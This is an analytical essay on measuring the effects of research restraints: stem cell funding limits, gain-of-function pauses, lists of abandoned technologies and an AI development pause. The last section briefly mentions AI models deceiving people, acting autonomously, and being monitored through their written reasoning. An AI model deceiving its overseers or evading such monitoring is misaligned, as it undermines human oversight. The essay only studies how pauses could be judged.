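
*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a restricted group with the change over the same period in a similar unrestricted one. If insect virus papers would also have risen by 40 without the cut, there would have been 140 a year rather than 90, so the cut reduced output by 50 papers a year. Researchers often compare percentages instead, especially when one group is much larger than the other. Plant virus papers rose by 50 per cent, and the same growth would have produced 150 insect virus papers. The actual figure of 90 is 40 per cent below that.

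Both answers assume that the two fields would have grown at similar rates without the cut. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to.

The estimate also assumes that the cut did not affect the comparison field. If researchers move into that field because of a restraint, the restraint looks more effective than it was. Suppose insect virologists who lost their grants switched to plant viruses and wrote 20 of the 120 plant virus papers. Without the cut there would have been only 100, a rise of 25 per cent. The expected number of insect virus papers is then 125, and the shortfall is 28 per cent rather than 40.

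### The American limits on stem cell research

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying an embryo, so public funding was controversial. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, published guidelines that would have allowed grants for work on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory). The NIH planned to consider proposals the following March. George W. Bush became president in January 2001, and his administration put the proposals on hold. That August he announced that federal money could pay for research on lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones. Scientists could still do both with private or state money.

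The 2001 US restriction on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research also opened the way to the first federal grants for such work. The previous administration had invited proposals but never funded any. Whether the policy held research back therefore depends on what it is compared with. It was generous compared with no federal money, but less than many scientists had expected. Most of the approved lines were contaminated with mouse cells, and few were of any use for treating patients.

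*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect from citations. It took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells listed in a June 2001 NIH report and counted the later papers that cited each one, each year from 1996 to 2007. Anyone building on the early discoveries would almost have had to cite at least one of these papers. For comparison, it used 51 core papers on RNA interference (a way of switching off genes) listed by a company that sold products for that research.

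In both fields, the study recorded whether each citing paper's corresponding author worked in the United States. These records made it possible to test whether American stem cell research lost ground to foreign research faster than American research on RNA interference did. The comparison accounts for the general growth of science abroad, which was lowering the American share in many fields.

American output was an estimated 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The shortfall was 51 per cent in 2001, 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was small enough to be due to chance.

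American stem cell research kept growing in absolute terms. American scientists led 442 of the papers that cited the core stem cell papers up to the end of 2001, and 1,604 in the next six years. The policy appears to have slowed American growth in a field that was expanding everywhere.

After 2003, researchers at the 25 leading American universities almost returned to the expected level, while those at other American institutions recovered only partly. Over the whole period, the average shortfall was about 33 per cent in the first group and 46 per cent in the second. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006, a large sum for a field that received about $24 million from the federal government in 2005. But Harvard had to keep this work physically separate from anything that federal grants paid for,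 and some of its scientists ran two laboratories.

Working with foreign partners was another way around the limits. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell below the expected level in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number with only American authors fell the most. State money came too late to start the recovery, because no state paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005.

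### Whether RNA interference was a fair comparison

RNA interference is a good comparison for stem cell research in several ways. American scientists pioneered both fields in 1998, biologists thought them about equally important, and no policy restricted RNA interference. The techniques were also so different that a stem cell laboratory could not easily switch, which makes it less likely that the restrictions pushed researchers into the comparison group.

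Other features of the comparison are less reassuring. American authors led about three-quarters of the core papers on RNA interference but only a third of those on stem cells. Several leading stem cell groups were in Israel, Australia and Britain, so that field may have been more likely to grow abroad regardless of American policy. The year-by-year estimates also put American stem cell output at 64 per cent of the comparison level in 1999 and 89 per cent in 2000, before the policy existed. These early estimates are imprecise because there were few papers to count, but the one for 1999 suggests that the two fields were not following the same trend.

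The measure also compares the United States with other countries, some of which, including Britain and Israel, were increasing their commitment to stem cell research. Foreign expansion that the American policy did not cause would look like an American loss. When an American scientist gave up a project and a foreign laboratory took it over, the American count fell and the foreign count rose, so the estimate counted the project twice.

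Bush announced the policy in August 2001, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so the policy can hardly have caused the 51 per cent shortfall in 2001. The more likely cause is the uncertainty that followed the November 2000 election, together with the hold on proposals. They accept this and treat the uncertainty and the policy as a single shock. Their estimate therefore includes the effect of uncertainty about funding as well as the effect of the limits.

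They repeated the analysis with two other comparison groups. One was papers on any subject printed next to the core stem cell papers in the same journals. The other was core papers on adult and animal stem cells, which the policy did not restrict.

| American shortfall in embryonic stem cell research | Compared with RNA interference | Compared with neighbouring papers | Compared with other stem cell research |
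|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% | 37% | 28% (may be chance) |
| 2002–03 | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| 2004–07 | 29% | 23% | None |

Furman and colleagues distrust the comparison with other stem cells, because laboratories could easily move from embryonic cells to adult or animal ones. Such moves should have made the shortfall look larger, as they did with the plant virologists, but this comparison shows the smallest shortfall of the three. American work on other stem cells must therefore have fallen behind too. Perhaps the policy discouraged stem cell research of every kind, since many laboratories combined several types of cell. Or the United States may have been falling behind in the whole field for unrelated reasons, in which case the policy did not cause the shortfall after 2003. The loss in 2002 and 2003 is better supported, because it appears in all three comparisons.

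### California's response

In 2004 California set aside $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research, in response to the federal limits. The effect is hard to measure because no other state is much like California.

The *synthetic control* method deals with this by building a comparison state out of several real ones. Suppose that before the programme California published 160 stem cell papers a year, one other state published 200 and another 100. A blend of 60 per cent of the larger state and 40 per cent of the smaller also comes to 160. If the two states later publish 250 and 125 papers, the blend comes to 200. If California then publishes 240, it is 20 per cent above the blend. In practice, researchers choose the weights so that the blend follows the state with the programme over many years before it began, because a close match in one year could be a coincidence.

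Researchers can test the result by repeating the calculation as if another state had received the money. If gaps of 20 per cent often appear in states that had no programme, California's gap is no evidence that the money had any effect.

Staudt and a co-author applied this method in *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* and found that California produced 20 per cent more stem cell publications than its synthetic control after the programme began. The average quality of the papers, judged from their citations and text, hardly changed.

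The 20 per cent figure estimates the effect of state money, not of the federal limits, which applied to both California and its comparison states. It still suggests that another funder can make up for some of what a government declines to pay for. The estimate may be too high if California attracted scientists from the comparison states, since their departure would have lowered the baseline.

### Security rules for anthrax and Ebola research

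Someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators in autumn 2001, killing five people. In response, Congress passed laws requiring laboratories that held the most dangerous pathogens to register and their staff to pass background checks. Many scientists expected the laws to hinder research on these organisms.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) examined publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. The number of papers and the number of scientists writing them both increased. The study also found two signs of harm. More authors joined and left these fields each year than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an ordinary hospital bacterium used for comparison. Each paper also cost roughly two to five times as much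 in research funding as before.

The government greatly increased spending on biodefence at the same time, so the increase in papers does not mean that the rules were harmless. To judge their effect, we would need to know how many papers the same money would have produced without them. The higher cost per paper is hard to interpret for the same reason. If funding rises tenfold and the number of papers triples, each paper costs more than three times as much. This could happen without new rules, because new laboratories take years to build and the best projects may already have had grants.

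### The pause in gain-of-function funding

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research meant to make influenza viruses, or the viruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also encouraged scientists with other funding to stop such research. Biologists call experiments that give an organism new abilities *gain-of-function* research.

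Shea's briefing for Congress, *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (2014), reports that the NIH's infectious disease institute wrote to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. The institute had made 1,008 grants in 2013. Officials hoped to have a new policy within a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports that NIH then made the research eligible for funding again, with an extra review.

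Such a small pause would be hard to detect in publications even if it had stopped all the work it covered. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 that involved gain of function or its opposite, loss of function. About half of them, or roughly 155 a year, had American authors. If each of the 18 projects would otherwise have produced one such paper a year, a complete halt would have lowered the American total by about 12 per cent. Growth in the field or an unusually productive year could hide much of that drop.

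The relevant papers are also hard to identify. A single study often adds some functions to a pathogen and removes others, and CSET notes that scientists cannot always predict whether an experiment will make an organism more or less dangerous. The pause applied to experiments with a certain aim, so scientists could continue similar work with a different aim. They could also publish results from before the pause.

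The years just before 2014 are a poor baseline too. Influenza researchers had voluntarily paused gain-of-function work with the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2012 and 2013, so the later pause interrupted a field that had only recently restarted. Agency heads could also exempt projects they considered urgent for public health or national security. Shea called the extent and impact of the pause unclear and suggested that scientists might leave the field or that the work might move abroad. If the work did move abroad, foreign laboratories would be a misleading comparison group.

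### The policy of July 2026

The United States is now replacing its earlier rules with a much broader restraint. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research on any biological agent. The prohibition covers research that could seriously harm society and that aims to produce, produces, or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven listed outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. Scientists may still receive federal funding for research that might produce such an outcome if an independent review body finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Privately funded work remains legal.

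CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported in July that the policy would be implemented in mid-November. The policy is dated 20 July and gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance, so the deadline was 17 November. In early December it was not publicly clear whether the agencies had met it. Another passage of the policy allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027, which is also the deadline for research institutions to set up their own review committees.

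November 2026 would in any case be the wrong date for a before-and-after comparison, because the restrictions began earlier. In May 2025, after an order from President Trump, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would stop accepting applications for this kind of research. A further *Implementation Update* (2025), published that June, covered terminating or suspending existing projects. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. The suspension ends only when the new guidance and review body are in place. Funded research could therefore increase once the policy takes full effect and paused projects pass review, and a comparison using that date could wrongly suggest that the prohibition had encouraged research.

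A better study would start from the years before May 2025 and use several kinds of data.

| What to find out | Useful data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How much of this research there would have been | Grant applications from before May 2025, sorted by the new definition | Reviewers may disagree about what the definition covers |
| Whether scientists conceal it | Random audits of their declarations | Auditors see the proposal more easily than the experiment |
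| Whether it moves to private funding | Yearly reports from institutions on work without federal money | Institutions that receive no federal money need not report |
| Whether it moves abroad | Publications by foreign laboratories | Foreign research may grow for other reasons |
| Whether harmless research suffers | Applications and papers on pathogens that spread slowly or are treatable | Budgets and scientific fashions also change |

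The audits could be especially valuable for estimating how many declarations are false. Every scientist who applies for federal money must declare in writing whether the project might meet the definition, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations at random each year. If a random quarter contained five false declarations, there would probably be about 20 in all. Estimates of the chance of detecting secret research are usually guesses, but here officials would know the chance that a false declaration is audited.

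Harmless research needs its own measure because several critics expect the policy's vague wording to deter it. 虎嗅网 quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict. If scientists abandon ordinary tuberculosis research, total research output on pathogens will fall, and anyone looking only at that total might credit the policy with reducing danger. Tuberculosis research also could not then serve as a comparison group.

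None of these data would show whether the policy prevented a pandemic. If the banned research had a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year, it would have had a 90 per cent chance of causing none in ten years even if it had continued.

### Geoengineering before and after 2006

Sometimes the best time to study a restraint is when it ends. For years most climate scientists avoided publishing on geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming. Its best-known form is spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes this avoidance as a taboo that the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke in 2006. Scientists had been publishing one or two papers a year on the subject, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50.

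General growth in climate research can't explain a rise of that size. Even if the whole field had doubled in three years, one or two papers would have become only two to four. But other changes might have affected this subject more than the rest of climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a major assessment in 2007, concern about warming was growing, and many scientists had lost hope that governments would cut emissions fast enough. Crutzen wrote his essay for this last reason. If that loss of hope was spreading anyway, someone else might have broken the taboo a year or two later, and Crutzen's essay would only have made the rise happen sooner.

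The number of papers also measures publication rather than research. Some scientists may have been thinking about geoengineering for years without publishing, so part of the rise could be a backlog. Other papers were presumably replies to Crutzen, and an essay by a less famous scientist would have drawn fewer replies.

A difference-in-differences study could separate some of these explanations. Papers on removing carbon dioxide from the air might be a reasonable comparison, because the same alarm about emissions would have encouraged them. If they increased about as steeply after 2006 as geoengineering papers did, the taboo was probably not what had held geoengineering back, whereas a much smaller increase would make the taboo a better explanation.

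The end of the taboo on papers did not bring outdoor tests. AI Impacts counts two attempts to test the stratospheric method outdoors between 2010 and March 2023, neither of which went ahead. It attributes this to climate scientists, whose opposition makes public funding scarce, and to environmental groups that campaigned against particular experiments. Two attempts are too few for statistics, so each has to be examined separately to find out what stopped it, as with the plans to edit embryos.

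### When there is nothing to count

Difference-in-differences and synthetic controls fail when nobody has ever done what a restraint forbids. No cloned children are known in countries with or without cloning bans, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero, whether nobody wanted a clone or a shared norm prevented births everywhere. A synthetic control also gives zero, because any weighted average of countries without clones has no clones.

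Researchers can still measure the steps that lead to the forbidden act. They could ask whether countries with cloning bans publish less on cloned human embryos, or whether limits on embryo editing reduce investment in it. From this they could learn whether the restraint affects how many people are able to go further, but not how many of those people would have done so.

The size of effect that matters also depends on whether the aim is to reduce an activity or to prevent it entirely. A policy that cuts research by 40 per cent has clearly had an effect. But suppose that clinics would have made ten attempts at a forbidden procedure over some period, and a restraint of the same strength reduces the expected number to six. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none occurs is exp(−6), or about 1 in 400. For an even chance of no attempts, the restraint would have to cut the expected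 number by 93 per cent. The American stem cell limits never came near a reduction of that size, though they were not meant to.

American stem cell research recovered, but scientists may find other restraints harder to get around. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to get around funding conditions most often when the field is exciting, other money is available, and most scientists disagree with the reason for the rule. All three were true of embryonic stem cells in 2001. By contrast, few scientists want to attempt reproductive cloning, and most agree that nobody should. Embryo editing has wealthy backers, but many of the scientists who could do the work still support a moratorium. The 14-day limit is closest to the stem cell case, because many embryologists disagree with it and are eager to grow embryos past it. In Britain, though, that would be a crime even with private funding.

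## What lists of abandoned technologies can show

A single field often has too few forbidden acts to count, so several writers have searched many fields for technologies that people apparently could have developed but did not. If such cases are common, restraint may be easier than sceptics think. But the number of cases depends heavily on how the writers choose them.

### Three collections

Grace's 2022 list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, recreational drugs, human cloning and much of medical research. Grace argues that people often slow down valuable technologies out of caution, and that the economic forces pushing technology forward are weaker than most people believe. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although these infections killed about 500,000 people a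 year worldwide. Grace acknowledges that the list is rough, and only guesses that its entries have substantial economic value.

A much longer survey by Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, includes "about 160 candidate cases", though many need much more analysis, according to Maas. *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas's summary of the project on Verfassungsblog, mentions French hovertrains, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they gave up. Maas argues that states have held back from strategically promising technologies more often than their rational interests would suggest, and more often than people expected at the time. But Maas accepts that their reasons are hard to establish. Some thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, and others were distracted by political infighting. Maas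 attributes only "a few cases" to genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure.

The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a *resisted technological temptation* as a case where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists plausible cases the group has not investigated, such as airships and using nuclear explosions in construction.

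In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, who did the three case studies, draws the boldest conclusion, that regulation can stop progress in one industry for decades while the rest of society carries on much as before. The main example is American nuclear power. Heninger says there were no new plants from 1978 to 2023, but concedes in a footnote that this is not quite fair, because the period runs from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. During those years, builders also finished plants they had already started, including a reactor begun in 1973 and completed in 2016. Heninger adds that effective bans take a concerted effort, and that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years.

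These collections can support different conclusions. Any of Maas's cases, including those that ended in a bureaucratic quarrel, is evidence against the view that every promising technology is inevitable. But a case has to meet something like the AI Impacts definition to show that concern about harm can overcome a strong temptation to develop a technology.

### Why lists may miss restraint

Maas thinks the survey probably underestimates how common restraint is. It includes only publicly documented cases, and a technology that nobody built leaves few records. Weapons that arms control failed to stop are well known, while those that were never built tend to become "obscure footnotes". Later observers may also assume that a state dropped a technology only because it could never have worked, and would otherwise have raced to build it.

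The history of very large nuclear bombs supports Maas on this point. When the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb in October 1961, the White House said the United States had considered such weapons years earlier and found that they offered no essential military capability. Dismissing the Soviet bomb as a political stunt became fashionable in both countries. But *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) used declassified documents to show that American commanders had badly wanted a similar weapon.

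In 1957 the head of the US Strategic Air Command made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked President Eisenhower whether such a weapon was consistent with moral law. Eisenhower ordered a review, which concluded that developing it was probably "not appropriate", largely because of the bad publicity it would attract. The command kept pressing for the bomb and expected a test in 1958, but Eisenhower limited the whole test series to 15 megatons. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory said they could supply the bomb even without a test. A list of restraints based on the White House's statement would have omitted this case.

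The air force gave up less than the number of megatons suggests. The United States deployed a bomb of about 25 megatons. The radius of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the explosive energy, so a 60-megaton bomb would have extended that radius by about a third.

Restraint can also make a technology look unviable. Rick Korzekwa notes in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. The high costs that people now blame for nuclear power's failure may therefore be an effect of the restraint.

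### Why lists may exaggerate restraint

People who compile these lists start from things that don't exist, or hardly exist, and may credit restraint when the real reason was cost, failure or lack of interest. They could even count Grace's example of eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without any rule, as successful restraint. Grace uses it to illustrate how people can all behave alike without a treaty, and does not include it among the valuable technologies. But some listed cases are similar, such as Heninger's example that nobody has cloned the most effective soldiers. Heninger names no army that wanted to, and the clones would take about 18 years to grow old enough to serve.

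Valuable technologies can also go undeveloped when nobody is restraining them. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. This is good evidence for Grace's view that economic forces are weak, but it also weakens the case for crediting restraint when other technologies go undeveloped. If a drug as useful as penicillin could be delayed for 11 years without any opposition, a delay of that length in a controversial technology may have nothing to do with the controversy.

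Some of Maas's explanations have obvious alternatives. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to a preference for petrol cars, which seemed more masculine and appealed to people who wanted to go touring. Weak batteries would explain the decline at least as well, and would also explain why drivers preferred petrol cars for touring.

Korzekwa acknowledges a similar problem with the three AI Impacts cases. The benefits to society might be worth trillions of dollars, but it's unclear who could have captured them, so the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Korzekwa calls this "the biggest reason for doubt" about the cases. Many of the benefits of nuclear power are improvements in public health, which no power company can charge for. Companies often neglect benefits they can't sell, even without an ethical norm against pursuing them. Korzekwa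 adds that some of the gains were private, since replacing American coal plants with nuclear ones could save tens of billions of dollars a year. Some government agencies also exist to provide public benefits.

An invented example shows how differently the two biases can affect a count. Suppose an army considers 100 new weapons. It builds 60, drops 30 because they fail or cost too much, and drops 10 for fear of the harm they would do. Records survive for half of the weapons in each dropped group, so historians know of 15 from the first group and five from the second. The army showed restraint in 10 cases, but a historian who attributes every known abandonment to restraint will count 20, and one who assumes that a weapon was unworkable unless a document proves otherwise might count one.

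### The possibility principle

Political scientists have the same difficulty with revolutions and wars. To learn what causes revolutions, they have to compare countries that had one with countries that did not, but almost every country in almost every year had none. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to include cases without the event only if the event was possible. The United States had no social revolution in 1900, but few scholars would consider it a useful test of a theory of social revolutions.

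For an abandoned technology, the event is that somebody develops or uses it. The principle then becomes a test with two conditions:

1. *Ability.* On the evidence available at the time, someone could have developed or used the technology within about ten years.
2. *Demand.* Someone with the power to go ahead expected to gain more than it would cost them, leaving aside any penalties or disapproval.

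Both conditions should describe the technology as it was when the restraint began. Otherwise, the test would exclude a technology that became expensive because of the restraint. Passing the test does not show that the restraint worked, because the technology may still have failed for other reasons.

*Appendix F*, which accompanies a study of economic nationalism, criticizes Mahoney and Goertz's principle because researchers have to choose for themselves the point at which an event becomes possible. The appendix tests two cut-offs, and each excludes only a negligible number of cases. It also argues that irrelevant cases do limited damage, because they tend to hide a real relationship rather than create a false one. That argument is less reassuring for lists of abandoned technologies, because anyone who simply counts the entries treats each irrelevant case as a success.

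### Five cases from the lists

In July 1954 the physicist Edward Teller told the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee about Gnomon, a 1,000-megaton bomb that would set off Sundial, a 10,000-megaton bomb. Sundial could have started fires across an area the size of France. One adviser thought it would contaminate the earth. The committee's chairman, Isidor Rabi, called the talk of it "an advertising stunt", according to *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein 2012). Livermore nevertheless worked on Gnomon for several years.

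In 1958 the air force asked about weapons of up to 1,000 megatons. Its staff concluded that using one might be feasible but was not desirable, because the radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's territory and the weapon might be impractical to test. If the air force did not want a bomb of that size, it had even less reason to want Sundial, which was ten times larger, so the case fails the demand condition.

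*Radiological weapons* spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020) reports that three countries tested them repeatedly before deciding not to deploy them, so the weapons pass the ability condition. They also passed the demand condition, at least at first, since governments paid for the programmes.

*Death Dust*, by Meyer, Bidgood and Potter, compares the American and Soviet radiological weapons programmes of the 1940s and 1950s. They told Kaplan in an interview that the weapons were hard to produce and maintain, came to seem less useful than chemical and nuclear weapons, and did not seem much of a threat in enemy hands. The American programme also had no dedicated production facilities, because plutonium for ordinary bombs had priority. The Soviet programme faded once its senior supporters were gone. The two governments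 also tried and failed to secure a treaty against radiological weapons.

This case belongs in the sample but does not count as a success for ethical or legal restraint. It also complicates Maas's argument about missing records. Historians had written little about these programmes, as Maas would predict, but closer study mostly found practical reasons for abandoning them.

Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft projects to "risk concerns and costs." If cost alone would have ended them, the fear of a reactor crashing made no difference. To apply the test, one would need to know whether engineers could have built a useful aircraft and whether an air force would have wanted it at that price. Maas's short entry answers neither question, so the case remains undecided.

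Researchers ran at least 60 vaccine challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, so they knew how to do them. During the covid pandemic, the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks earlier trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics committees are a plausible reason for the delay, since they expect blame if a volunteer dies but little credit for a faster vaccine. It is less certain how much drug companies wanted challenge trials. They spend billions of dollars a year on trials and would presumably like quicker ones, but Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling their vaccines two months earlier.

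For strep A vaccine trials, the American ban is a clear restraint, and researchers could probably have tested a candidate vaccine on volunteers. The number of deaths from strep A shows how much a vaccine could have helped patients, but not whether a company expected to profit from one.

| Case | Able to do it? | Wanted by someone who could go ahead? | Main reason for the absence or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
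| 10-gigaton bomb | Not established | No | No military use |
| Radiological weapons | Yes | Yes, at first | Technical problems and better alternatives |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Unclear | Unclear | Risk and cost, in unknown proportions |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Yes | Probably | Ethical rules |
| Strep A vaccine trials | Probably | Unclear | A regulator's ban |

The lists appear to contain five cases of restraint, but only two are probable successes, both in medicine. Removing the bomb and the aircraft leaves three cases. One of these is radiological weapons, which governments abandoned mainly for reasons other than restraint. If the demand condition requires a company that clearly expected to profit, neither medical case meets it, and no successes remain.

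The test also supports adding the 60-megaton bomb as a case. It meets both conditions better than any of the five, and there is documentary evidence that political limits helped to stop it.

Two in five is not a reliable estimate for Maas's 160 candidates, because these five cases are not a random sample. Many of the others may be stronger or weaker.

### Choosing the sample in advance

Even if every case on a list passed the test, the list would not show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, and then picks promising ones to investigate. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint can happen, but it leaves out equally tempting and dangerous technologies that people went on to develop. With 160 cases of restraint, restraint would be normal if there were 200 such technologies in total, but very rare if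 there were 20,000.

A fair sample would consist of technologies that once looked promising, chosen without regard to what happened to them later. Historians could take every weapon on a military wish list from 1958, or every project in a funding body's old files. People who saw only documents from that time would rate how feasible and valuable each one seemed. The historians would then follow all of them, including those that succeeded, for the same number of years.

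Lists of predicted breakthroughs are another possible source. *techno-optimism and the flop* examines which of 240 technologies that one magazine picked as breakthroughs made a significant difference to people's lives. But editors probably prefer inventions they hope will succeed, so these lists may include few technologies that frightened people.

With a fair sample, historians could estimate the effect of restraint without determining why each technology was abandoned. Suppose planners in 1958 rated 200 weapons as equally promising, and 100 of them threatened large numbers of civilians. Thirty years later, governments have abandoned 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 100. The difference of 15 is a rough estimate of how many weapons they gave up because of the danger to civilians. The estimate would be too high if the weapons that threatened civilians were also harder to build.

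Even this sample would miss the earliest form of restraint, when a scientist thinks of a terrible weapon and tells nobody, because no ministry would have a record of the idea.

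## Judging a pause in AI development

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, eight days earlier. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

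### What laboratories did after the letter

No major laboratory announced a pause. But in April 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". OpenAI did not say that it had begun training its next frontier model, meaning one at the limit of what AI can do, until May 2024. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. No other company released a model clearly more powerful than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter. From these facts alone, someone might think that the leading company had paused for twice as long as the signatories asked.

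OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 a month after releasing it, which matched part of the letter's request, but there is no sign that the letter was the reason. Altman did not say that the letter had influenced OpenAI's plans, and he complained that it lacked technical detail. OpenAI also kept building on GPT-4. It probably would not have been training a successor so soon anyway, since nearly three years had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4.

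Google did not do what the signatories had asked. In May 2023 it said that it was training Gemini, which it later described as better than GPT-4 on most tests, but it did not release the first Gemini models until December. Anyone who judged the pause by public releases would have missed this training and recorded six months without a violation.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, criticises the 2023 proposal for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says a pause "made little sense" then because laboratories could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, the pause would have failed in its purpose even if every laboratory had observed it.

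### A change in a trend

The main doubts about whether the bans on cloning and blinding lasers worked were whether anyone could have broken them and whether anyone wanted to. AI companies clearly want more capable models, and each new model is evidence that they can build them. The remaining questions are whether outsiders would notice a violation and whether the pause, rather than something else, slowed a company down.

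AI capability also grows with each model, rather than arriving in a single event like the birth of the first cloned child, so a pause that works will appear as a flatter line on a graph. The formula for the chance of a clean record is of little use here, because there is something to measure every few weeks. An evaluator needs to estimate where the line would have gone without the pause.

Most people who want an AI pause want it to gain time. Amodei, who now favours slowing down, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if laboratories used it to make models safe. A pause should therefore be judged by how many months it gained and how people used them.

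### Compute and benchmark scores

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it roughly from a company's chips and electricity, so it is an attractive basis for limits. But companies keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. A pause that banned only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

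Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records the best score to date. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI's o3 set a record of 147.1. Nearly four months later the record was only 147.5, although no company had announced a pause. GPT-5 then raised it to 150 in a day, and by early March 2026 it stood at 158.6, having risen at about 13 points a year over the whole period. If laboratories had agreed to a pause in mid-April 2025 and then ignored it, the nearly flat record would at first have made them look compliant.

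Each score is also uncertain. The record of 155 that GPT-5.2 Pro set in December 2025 has a margin of error of about two points either way. Scores can change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has 153.1 in one Epoch AI table and 154.0 in another. A point on this scale doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, so whether progress looks steady depends partly on how the scale is built.

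### Pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed a different measure. Companies build a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. In *post-training*, which now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, the company rewards the model for solving problems and giving useful answers. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage:

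loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. *Perplexity* is exp(loss). A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a coin toss.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that all developers should use this measure. He also proposed common limits on perplexity and other measurements. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had met a stated condition, such as finding a successor to monitoring models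 by reading their written reasoning.

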